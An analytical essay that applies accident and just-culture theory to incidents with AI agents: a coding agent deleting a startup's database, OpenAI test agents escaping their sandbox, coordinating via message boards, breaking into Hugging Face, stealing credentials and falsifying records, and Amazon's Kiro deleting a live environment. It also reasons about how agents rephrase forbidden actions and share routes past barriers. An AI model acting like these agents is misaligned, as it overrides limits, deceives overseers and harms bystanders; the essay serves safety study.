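The PocketOS deletion belongs in the linear, tightly coupled cell, with dams. It took seconds and the API offered no way to undo it, so the coupling was tight. The interactions were linear because one valid token and one request were enough to delete the data.

Perrow's test for complexity is whether the system's designers anticipated the interaction, and Railway had documented that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. One could still argue that the interactions were more complex than this suggests, because a problem in staging reached the live database through a token created for web addresses. Perrow lists shared connections of this kind among the signs of complexity, and Crane says he had no idea the token could do that.

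*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, makes a similar distinction. In the last days of the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. A timing error had built up because the computer had been running for so long. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the article concludes that the accident was not normal, because specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction. Railway likewise had a remedy in use, as its dashboard held deletions for 48 hours.

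The rental firms were less tightly coupled to PocketOS than PocketOS was to its storage. Perrow treats substitutes that happen to be available as a sign of loose coupling. The firms could use their emails, calendars and payment records, so losing the database did not stop their business completely.

### The OpenAI incident on the grid

The interactions at OpenAI were clearly complex. Agents used a store meant to supply software to exchange messages and reach the internet. A shared credential let separate runs write to the same place, and tasks that no agent could complete gave agents a reason to look there. Some of the July agents had also trained while the earlier message board existed, which created a feedback loop.

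The coupling is harder to place. The first file appeared in the store in April and the break-in came in July, and OpenAI could have paused its tests at any point in between. For most of that time, OpenAI's testing fits the complex but loosely coupled cell, where Perrow puts research and development firms. Events moved much faster during the attack, and again on 19 July, when agents read stored secrets while staff were still investigating. The agents could act in minutes while the people responsible for them took hours or weeks, so a single point on the grid can't represent the coupling.

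The events of May come closest to a system accident. The package store, the credential and the spreadsheet task each looked harmless, and apparently nobody foresaw what they would produce together. The July restart was different because by then responders had found the message board and OpenAI's leaders knew that someone had taken over the store. Like the Patriot failure, the break-in followed from a known problem.

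OpenAI could have kept the tests stopped even if nobody had predicted the new route the agents used after the repair. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having listed every possible cause of sinking.

Both classifications depend partly on what counts as a part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* notes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. If the link between the sandbox and the package store is a component, then that component failed in May, and even the early events count as a component-failure accident. Perrow accepted that people could argue about such boundaries endlessly, so the reasons for a classification matter more than the label.

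### Can deliberate circumvention be a normal accident?

Perrow's operators make mistakes, but they don't look for gaps in the safeguards as the OpenAI agents did. To Hugging Face's security staff, the event was an attack, but to OpenAI it was an accident in the sense that nobody there wanted or ordered it.

"Normal accident" may therefore describe how OpenAI came to be running agents that searched for a way out, but it doesn't describe how the agents got through each barrier. In Perrow's account, catastrophes are rare because many conditions have to coincide by chance. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because other necessary conditions, such as the right wind or a nearby population, were missing. Agents that search for a route don't have to wait for chance, because they can try one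 combination of conditions after another and tell each other which ones work. A long record without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such agents than for a chemical plant.

Perrow extends his theory beyond unintentional failures by naming terrorism among the newer "risky systems". In the article, though, he does not work out what changes when someone is looking for a combination of failures that will cause disaster.

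### The argument that such accidents are welcome

The Foundation for American Innovation's August 2026 commentary, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, argues that people should expect incidents like this one and even welcome them. It uses the Morris worm as a precedent. In November 1988, a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. System administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence. A response team at Carnegie Mellon University was officially announced five weeks later and began with four part-time workers. A wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The commentary recommends a similar network for AI agents rather than bans on whole categories of experiment.

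It openly departs from Perrow, saying he did not consider that society might accept normal accidents because they cost less than rebuilding a technology. This is rather unfair. He recommended abandoning a technology only where the potential for catastrophe was extreme, and he acknowledged that redesign makes systems less efficient. He also asked who bears the risk, and thought that a system's operators may be able to bear it, but bystanders less so, and future generations least of all. OpenAI ran the tests and stood to gain from the results, while Hugging Face, a bystander, lost private data and credentials.

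Perrow's position on a break-in that killed nobody may be close to the commentary's. They differ on agents that could cause mass deaths, where the first accident would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

Calling an accident both "normal" and "instructive" also creates a tension, because the exact combination of causes behind a true system accident may never recur, so correcting its details achieves little. Perrow describes a case in which American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials, and he calls the hundreds of corrective steps taken afterwards largely irrelevant. The OpenAI incident has many useful lessons largely because its causes were more ordinary than those of a true system accident, which makes the commentary's practical advice better than its title.

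It also gets some facts wrong. It says the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk, and uses this as evidence that victims and developers lack a way to share information. But OpenAI warned Hugging Face and told the public within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, though the two companies had investigated separately until then.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some of Perrow's contemporaries studied why certain dangerous organisations have so few accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that this work began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on studies of American air traffic control, flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than organisation theory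 predicted. Such "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, train constantly, use backups and avoid relying on trial and error. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that they pay attention to small signs of trouble, such as a refinery pump that keeps failing.

The two schools disagree about whether an organisation can combine central and local control. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. He also argues that complexity requires local control, because only people close to the work can understand an odd combination of small failures. He doubts that an organisation can have both. The Berkeley researchers reply that it can, if everyone shares the same goals and training. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

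Dulac and colleagues observe that the sailor can stop a landing but can't order one to go ahead. An AI company could similarly let any on-call responder stop a run but require senior approval to restart it.

Dulac and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of the Berkeley research, arguing that the organisations it studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which no AI developer can say about a large language model. Dulac and colleagues also object to treating reliability as safety. An agent that always finds some way to finish its task is reliable, but this may make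 it dangerous when the only remaining way is forbidden.

Leveson and her co-authors argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Instead of adding redundancy, engineers can remove a hazard, simplify the design, or fit an interlock, which blocks an action until some condition holds. The criticism is partly fair, but Perrow's article also recommends decoupling and simpler designs. The remaining dispute is whether the owners of dangerous systems will accept the cost of such changes. Leveson has an interest in the criticism because the paper presents her own model, STAMP, as the better alternative.

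The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on a harder case, searching formerly classified archives for close calls with American nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, who is not neutral, high-reliability theory did worse. Sagan's own summary in *Limits of safety* supports this. Sagan found that backup devices often created hidden shared failures, that tight coupling spread them, and that the interests of groups within the organisations limited what the organisations learned from near-accidents. A defender of the Berkeley school could reply that none of these close calls led to an accidental nuclear war. But Sagan's finding about learning is a problem for anyone who regards accidents as useful lessons, because the organisation that had the accident often controls what others can learn from it.

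### Applying the theory to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's grid into a checklist for AI systems. An analyst rates the coupling and complexity around each thing the AI can affect. Tight coupling gives a medium risk of a system accident if interactions are linear and a catastrophic risk if they are complex. The analyst also asks whether people could intervene in time, which depends on the delay before an action takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely people are watching, and whether they can correct the problem. The PocketOS deletion rates poorly on at least the delay and people's ability to correct the problem.

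To estimate the worst possible damage, Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI's part of the system. At PocketOS, this would have quickly raised the question of what the token could do. Other parts of the checklist are outdated. It estimates who might be harmed partly from the system's physical energy, and it classes computers as low-energy. Unless the technology is also poorly understood, the checklist then limits the victims to the system's own staff and users, which leaves out Hugging Face. The checklist's advice to add central control around a risky AI addresses only half of Perrow's dilemma, since central control suits tight coupling better than complexity.

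Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) keeps complexity and coupling but treats them as one of five sources of risk. His framework, SOTEC, covers structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know about the system) and cultural risks. He built it from 48 reports on a single accident, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018.

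One of his structural patterns, "test permeability", fits the OpenAI case well. In this pattern, a company releases experimental software into public spaces with few safety checks, so a fault in development directly affects people outside the company. Uber did this on purpose by testing on public roads, but OpenAI meant to keep its tests isolated. Uber's staff also had no power to halt testing when they saw a safety problem, unlike the sailors on the carriers.

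The Uber crash also shows that delays can be dangerous. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. After that second, the design ruled out emergency braking because a collision was already imminent. Uber had added slack in the wrong place, delaying the protective action while the dangerous one continued.

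### Loosening the coupling

Designers can change how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became practical. For AI agents, the equivalent changes are mostly in software:

| Change | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay deletions and outgoing transfers | Gives people time to cancel them | Work finishes later |
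| Keep the previous version of anything an agent changes | Makes mistakes reversible | Storage, and old data that the company may have a duty to erase |
| Stage permissions, from reading to writing, and from ten agents to thousands | Limits how far a mistake can spread before anyone sees it | Results arrive later |
| Give each run its own credential and package store | Removes a hidden connection between runs | More systems to maintain |

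The last change makes the interactions simpler, while the others mainly loosen the coupling. The changes also protect against different losses. A deleted database can be restored from an old version, but a secret that an agent has sent to a stranger cannot be recalled, so outgoing data needs to be checked before it is sent.

The fourth failure at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. A company should therefore remove a connection where it can, and add a safety device only where it can't.

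How much delays slow an agent depends on how selective they are. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in 20 minutes. Holding every command for 30 seconds would stretch the job to two hours, while holding only the two that delete something would stretch it to 21 minutes. Even a long hold on a deletion may add less time than that, because an agent can often keep working while the old volume still exists. Deciding which commands to hold is difficult, because a general-purpose agent can cause harm with a command that looks routine.

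Staging is harder to accept for a company that competes on speed, because starting tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did, produces results sooner than starting with a hundred and reading what they do. Perrow saw the same choice in nuclear power. Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient, while American utilities enlarged a small naval design to an unsafe size because large plants were cheaper to run. He expected competition to keep pushing companies in that direction, and he proposed making the owners of a risky system pay for its accidents.

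## Just culture: error, recklessness and who answers for an agent's action

Perrow wanted the owners of risky systems to pay for their accidents. Just culture is a rule for how an organisation should respond to the people who work inside such systems when something goes wrong. Unlike STAMP or the Swiss cheese model, it doesn't explain accidents, but investigators care about it because those people often know things that aren't in any log.

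Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argues that an organisation that punishes every unsafe act will stop hearing about them, and that one that forgives everything, including sabotage, will lose the respect of its staff. In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without fear, and they know which conduct the organisation will still punish.

### The reporting bargain

NASA has collected reports from American pilots since 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent record of violations. NASA removes names from the reports and can't punish anyone. It received about 400 reports a month at first and an average of more than 2,500 a month in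 1995.

British Airways made a similar promise to its crews. The number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number the airline rated as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds in two years.

These figures are good evidence that protection leads to more reports, but weaker evidence that more reports lead to fewer accidents. In a Swedish study that Reason cites, a reporting scheme drew more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. After workers were trained to recognise incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, though accidents were as frequent as before.

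Voluntary reports are useful even though an AI company can log everything an agent does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Logs also leave out people's reasons, so only the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June can explain why they advised letting the test continue.

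### Reason's questions

To decide whether someone deserves blame for an unsafe act, Reason proposes a series of questions:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, it was sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? A medical reason reduces the blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may have been reckless. Otherwise the system induced it.
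4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If not, the person may have been negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? That may call for more training, but it doesn't make this error blameworthy.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone with similar training and experience in the person's place, seeing events as they appeared at the time. If the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blaming the person only hides the faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure of doing better.

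Failing the test does not by itself make a person culpable. A technician's wiring mistake contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster, and a properly trained technician would have worked differently. But this one was largely self-taught and inadequately supervised, so Reason classes the mistake as system-induced. He estimates that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, though he bases this on experience and gives no data.

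### Marx on choices and Dekker on harm

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, sorts behaviour into three categories. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he describes human error as inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that someone has come to regard as acceptable, such as a nurse not checking a familiar patient's identity. Reckless behaviour is choosing to put others in danger, as a drunk driver does. Under a decision chart from the hospital group UMMS (2020), managers should console staff after human error, coach them after at-risk behaviour and consider corrective action after reckless behaviour. They should look for a system failure in every case.

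Marx wants managers to judge the choice and ignore the outcome. A surgeon who skips a safety check has made the same choice whether or not the patient comes to harm. By this standard, a company that left a token with unrestricted permissions in a file and lost nothing deserves the same response as PocketOS.

He also describes a difficulty that affects Reason's substitution test. Doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing standards only about half the time, and hospitals tolerate it. A doctor who doesn't wash would therefore pass the test, because so many colleagues do the same. Where safeguards have drifted, nearly everybody will pass, so the test can show that blaming one person is unfair but not that the common practice is safe.

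Sidney Dekker objects to grading culpability at all. His *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) describes the usual questions as which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what the consequences should be. Dekker would instead ask who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. Those hurt include the practitioner involved in the accident, known as the "second victim", and the surrounding community.

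Dekker argues that the retributive version leaves out the victims and encourages people to hide incidents, and that powerful people in an organisation find it fairer than others do. *Restorative Just Culture*, a paper on healthcare, adds that culpability charts typically lead to warnings and suspensions. This is hard to reconcile with Reason's estimate that nine in ten unsafe acts are blameless. But Dekker's approach depends on people telling the truth to those they have harmed, and a company's lawyers may advise against that.

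### A founder, a provider and a responder

Jer Crane created the token that the agent used to delete PocketOS's database. He meant to create the token but did not intend the deletion, and there is no sign that he knowingly broke a rule. Railway admitted that the easiest token to create gave too much access. Many founders would probably have made the same choice, so Crane passes the substitution test on the token. His defence is weaker for letting the external backup fall three months behind, which looks like at-risk behaviour in Marx's sense. He seems to have trusted Railway's own backups, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deleted them.

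Railway is harder to assess because Reason designed his questions for individuals. Whoever designed the immediate deletion broke no procedure, and automated programs relied on it. People who write the procedures will seldom be found at fault under the question about violations. Marx's categories work better here because they depend on what someone knew about the risk. By about 13 April, a Railway employee had told a customer that data deleted through the API could not be recovered, so at least one person there knew that a customer had lost data because of the design. Leaving the design in place for another eleven days was probably at-risk behaviour by the company. It would have been reckless only if somebody with the power to change the design had recognised the danger to other customers and dismissed it.

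On 27 June, the responder advised that OpenAI's test could continue. If a network search seemed normal in a hacking test, another responder might well have said the same. OpenAI also apparently had no rule requiring a pause. On the public evidence, it would be unfair to blame the responder.

The repair in early July is harder to excuse. In Reason's terms, Jake Williams's charge of negligence means that a competent security team would have added monitoring, and he may be right. But an investigator would still have to ask whether staff had the time, training and authority to add it before the tests resumed. If they didn't, whoever set those conditions is responsible for the failure.

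Dekker's questions cover people this grading leaves out. The rental firms needed their bookings back and an honest estimate of when that would happen. Crane waited more than a day without learning whether Railway could recover the data, and Railway was obliged to tell him even if no one there was culpable. Hugging Face needed to know quickly which credentials the agents had taken, regardless of how OpenAI treated its own staff.

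### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon blamed user error for a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system in mid-December 2025, but the Financial Times reported that the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused it (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses Kiro itself and sells it to others. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two outages.

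Amazon published a reply on Friday 20 February, judging by Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

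The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their headlines do. In its statement, Amazon doesn't dispute the 13 hours or what Kiro did, but argues that the same access problem could have arisen with any tool or with a person working by hand. That is true of the permission, but the permission only made the deletion possible. Applying the substitution test would mean asking whether an engineer with the same access would have chosen to delete a live environment. If most wouldn't have, the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon offers no evidence about what engineers would have done.

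A spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. But users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the vast majority of such requests, so this default may stop very few actions.

The "user" in this case was an Amazon employee using Amazon's agent on Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers wanted 80 per cent of developers to use the tool every week and tracked how many did. An investigator would want to know whether that target influenced how much access people gave the tool. Amazon made peer review compulsory for access to live systems, a sensible remedy that went beyond the user.

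Amazon published a second rebuttal (dated 11 March by the newsletter Last Week in AWS) after the Financial Times linked AI-written code to outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the tool supplied the advice. Another engineer who trusted the tool would probably have done the same, so under Reason's questions the wiki and the tool deserve scrutiny before the engineer does. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

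### Moral crumple zones

The engineers in such cases may become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a "moral crumple zone". The term applies to someone who had limited control over what an automated system did but takes most of the responsibility for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a person can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the reputation of the technology.

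One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots raised the nose of a plane that was stalling. When a pilot correctly lowered it, the angle returned to the range the computer accepted and the stall warning started again. American reporting concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft. The autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over control, which left the crew as the only part of the system that could have failed.

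Elish saw the same pattern after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described the software's failures.

The Kiro dispute only partly fits the idea. Blaming "user error" protects a product Amazon sells, but Amazon named nobody, and there is no public evidence that it disciplined anyone.

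Blame can also shift from people to software. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times blamed a "computer mistake" in a headline. The software was faulty, and blaming the technicians would have been wrong. But the mistake was also the work of the programmers who wrote the code and the executives who sold the machine.

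An AI agent can draw even more blame than a faulty program because it can write an apology. After PocketOS lost its database, headlines used the agent's "confession", which made the agent look like a culprit with a motive. Withdrawing a model can also focus blame on it. Dekker asks about dismissals, "If you fire someone, what have you fixed?" OpenAI had good reason to stop using its internal research model, but doing so did not fix how its teams passed warnings to each other.

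An investigator should be wary when the company that sells an agent blames the user, or when a company that only used the agent blames it, because each gains if the public accepts its explanation.

### Does the idea extend to the agent?

Some of Reason's questions are easier to answer about an agent than about a person. A developer can run the substitution test as an experiment by repeating an agent's task hundreds of times with another copy of the model, a different model or different instructions, whereas nobody can repeat the events of 27 June with a different responder.

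Nearly all the agents active on OpenAI's message board around the time of the attack joined in, so another copy would very probably have done the same. That would make blame inappropriate for a person, but for an agent it shifts attention from one run to the training that all the copies share. Substituting a different model is therefore a separate test. A few of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not unique to the internal research model.

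Punishment does not work on AI agents as it does on people. James Reason concludes from workplace research that immediate rewards change behaviour best, and that delayed punishment tends to cause resentment without improvement. He still supports punishing the few reckless people, because it protects their colleagues and shows everyone which behaviour is unacceptable. Stopping one agent does not change how its other copies behave unless somebody adds the event to their instructions or training. Training can change a model's later behaviour by adjusting the model itself, whether or not it fears anything.

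Training can penalise only the misconduct that the grader detects. If the grader relies mainly on the model's own disclosures, the model may learn to stop disclosing misconduct, much as the model that Baker and colleagues penalised learned to hide its cheating. An airline that disciplines pilots on the basis of their own reports creates a similar incentive.

In 2025, OpenAI experimented with a remedy it called "confessions". It rewarded a model for reporting honestly on its own conduct, separately from its reward for succeeding at the task. To see why the separation matters, suppose that an agent can complete a task only by cheating, that completing it earns one point, and that the grader catches cheating one time in five.

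| Scoring rule | Cheats and admits it | Cheats and denies it |
|---|---|---|
| An admission costs the point, and honesty earns nothing | 0 | 0.8 |
| An honest report earns *h* points and doesn't affect the task score | 0.8 + *h* | 0.8 + 0.8*h* |
| An honest report earns *h* points, but an admission costs the point | *h* | 0.8 + 0.8*h* |

Under the first rule, denial earns more reward than honesty. Under the second, honesty always earns 0.2*h* more than denial, because a denial passes as honest only when the cheating goes undetected. Under the third, honesty earns more only if *h* is greater than 4, or four times the reward for the task itself. A developer that uses confessions to take away rewards can therefore undo the benefit of asking for them. NASA's reporting system avoids this by keeping pilots' reports away from the FAA's enforcement staff.

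The parallel with aviation holds for the incentive but is weaker in three other respects. First, a confession does not by itself stop the misconduct. Under the second rule, an agent that honestly says it could not do the task earns only *h*, less than an agent that cheats and admits it. Second, the honesty grader must be able to catch some lies, so a model might learn to admit only the kinds of cheating that graders tend to find, whereas pilots' reports are most valuable when nobody else could have known what happened. Third, a pilot remembers the flight, while a model writes its report from the text of the session, and the report can be wrong even when the model is not trying to hide anything.

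Reason also lists ease of reporting among the conditions for a good scheme. Some of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a human but saw no way to reach one. Rewarding honest reports would not have helped these agents during the July tests unless OpenAI had also given them a way to submit them.

### Impunity and the duty to disclose

Blameless review can look like a way for companies to excuse themselves, because if nobody at OpenAI or Railway was culpable and an agent can't be punished, nobody seems to answer for the harm. Dekker acknowledges the suspicion that just culture lets people escape responsibility. *Regulation and criminal law enforcement in healthcare* explains that prosecutors regard retribution as essential to protecting society, whereas regulators increasingly avoid it because sanctions make organisations worse at learning.

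One reply is that just culture has always allowed for blame. Reason calls a no-blame culture neither feasible nor desirable, and Marx would punish recklessness even when it caused no harm.

A better reply is that the bargain is meant to protect employees from their employer and regulator, not a company from the people it has injured. Marx holds the surgeon accountable for the choice and the hospital for the harm. In New Zealand, as he describes it, a patient injured by a medical mistake claims from a public compensation scheme and complains to a regulator only if the doctor was reckless. Similarly, OpenAI could excuse its responder and still owe Hugging Face compensation and a full explanation. This reply works only if someone outside the company can find out what happened, which depends partly on the law.

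California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to be covered in January 2026. New York has since adopted California's definition.

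The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to produce it. OpenAI's agents disguised what they were doing and falsified some records while being tested on hacking, not deceit. Their actions might therefore qualify, but a lawyer could dispute almost every step of that argument.

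Even if OpenAI had read the rule broadly and treated the findings of 27 June as a critical safety incident, its 15-day deadline for reporting them would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm done. Reports are due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Serious harm to property counts, but Sidhu and colleagues note that near misses don't. The PocketOS deletion would probably fall outside this definition because the data was recovered, and it falls outside California's too. Sidhu and colleagues say some researchers want every incident and near miss reported, which would be closer to aviation's practice but could overwhelm the authorities that read the reports.

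California's law does have some features of a reporting culture. Members of the public can report incidents, so Hugging Face could have done so itself, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model (statute text at Counsel Stack). The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The law covers so few companies that readers may easily guess which one a summary describes.

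Whistleblower law also offers protection, but mainly to employees who expose a danger at their company. A responder who admits a bad decision needs protection from discipline, which is what NASA's scheme gives a pilot. AI companies could offer this themselves, as British Airways did, and let an outside body such as a university collect the reports. Staff would have more reason to trust a body that couldn't fire them or take their employer to court.

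## What the models miss when the component adapts

Hazard analysis developed around machines whose parts behave predictably. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional methods work best when most parts do not learn, adapt or develop new abilities, and when people have programmed their objectives explicitly. Unlike a thermostat, an AI agent that can't finish its task one way may well try another, and a later version of the model may have learned from the attempt.

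Such a component puts five assumptions under strain:

- A hazard meets the gaps in the barriers by chance.
- The component behaves in use as it did when somebody analysed it.
- Variation in its behaviour isn't aimed at the controls.
- Copies of the component fail independently.
- An investigator can find out what a controller believed.

No accident model depends on all five assumptions. The Swiss cheese model, as usually read, assumes that the holes line up by chance and that the layers fail independently. FRAM assumes that variation isn't aimed at anything, and STAMP assumes that someone can establish what the controllers believe. Any analysis done in advance assumes that behaviour will stay roughly constant.

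### Searching for a gap

In Reason's picture, holes in several barriers line up for a moment and a hazard happens to pass through. Suppose that such a path is open once in 10,000 tries. A single agent that tries once will almost certainly fail. If 1,200 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. That is roughly the number of agents on OpenAI's July message board, but agents rarely stop after one try. With ten tries each, the chance rises to about 70 per cent. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions during the break-in, according to The Decoder. Many of those were not attempts to get past a barrier, but 17,600 real attempts at these odds would succeed 83 per cent of the time.

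A single agent can also search for a way around a rule by rewording the action it forbids. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that correctly rejects a forbidden action, then rephrases much the same action until one version no longer seems forbidden. A written rule that holds 99 times in 100 has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in 50 rephrasings.

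Agents that share what they learn do better. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 possible routes is open and that agents choose routes at random. A shared list of dead ends saves them from repeating one another's failures:

| Total tries | Chance of success without sharing | Chance of success with a shared list of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 11% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

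Sharing partial successes matters far more than the list, which hardly matters at first. If the path has two stages and a try at either one succeeds once in 100, an agent that has to pass both in a single try succeeds once in 10,000. If an agent that passes the first stage can let the others start from the second, the group needs about 200 tries on average, and 1,200 are almost certain to be enough. The attack on Hugging Face developed this way, with agents building on credentials and methods that others had posted.

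These odds are invented, and real agents don't choose at random. They try what looks promising to them, which depends partly on their training. OpenAI's repair in early July removed the agents' means of communication, but within a day of the restart they had built another. They did this twice, independently. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent behind the main message board did not know about a smaller one that others had started a few hours earlier. For these agents, the odds of finding a new channel were evidently much higher than one in 10,000.

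Unlike a chance alignment of holes, a search fails many times before it succeeds, which gives defenders chances to detect it. Suppose each try has a one-in-10,000 chance of success and a one-in-1,000 chance of raising an alert, and any alert stops every agent. The agents' chance of succeeding before an alert is then 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9 per cent, however long they keep trying. If alerts don't stop any agents, the chance of success approaches certainty as they keep trying. On 27 June OpenAI had the alert but let the run continue.

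### Behaviour that changes after the analysis

An agent's behaviour can change abruptly when a company replaces the model, which Carlucci and colleagues call a "model swap discontinuity". They derive a constraint from their STPA that safeguards must always match what the model can do and how much it does unsupervised. If the model exceeds what the safeguards can handle, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. The constraint is sound, but detecting the mismatch is the hard part. OpenAI, for example, learned how its persistent model behaved in that sandbox by running it there.

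A model's behaviour can also seem to change when it has not. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, a test of 20 runs has an 82 per cent chance of missing it, while a deployment of 1,200 runs will contain about a dozen cases. Staff who compare the two may conclude that the model has become worse, although only the number of runs has increased.

Groups of agents change fastest. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents on the message board invented personal mailboxes, holds and vetoes for shared equipment, and a way to transfer files in pieces. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically. A control diagram drawn on the first evening would have been out of date by the weekend. An analyst can't redraw the diagram every few hours, but could decide in advance which changes would invalidate it, such as any communication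 between agents that the design is supposed to keep apart.

### Variation aimed at the controls

FRAM assumes that nobody is working against the controls. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this assumption would fail if an agent strategically adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring. The four patterns of erosion they describe can occur without any such strategy.

The July agents did target controls. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. But they mostly worked around checks that blocked their next step, and the researchers call the examples they saw "fairly myopic".

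This puts the agents somewhere between a careless worker and a saboteur. Like someone who wedges a fire door open to carry boxes through, they aren't trying to cause harm, but they do look for safeguards in their way and defeat them. FRAM can still describe how the people around such an agent loosen permissions over months for good reasons. It will tend to underestimate the consequences, because the agent may find a loosened permission within minutes and use it on purpose.

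### Copies that resemble one another

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. For example, an agent created the first mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent proposed mailboxes too, and Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently.

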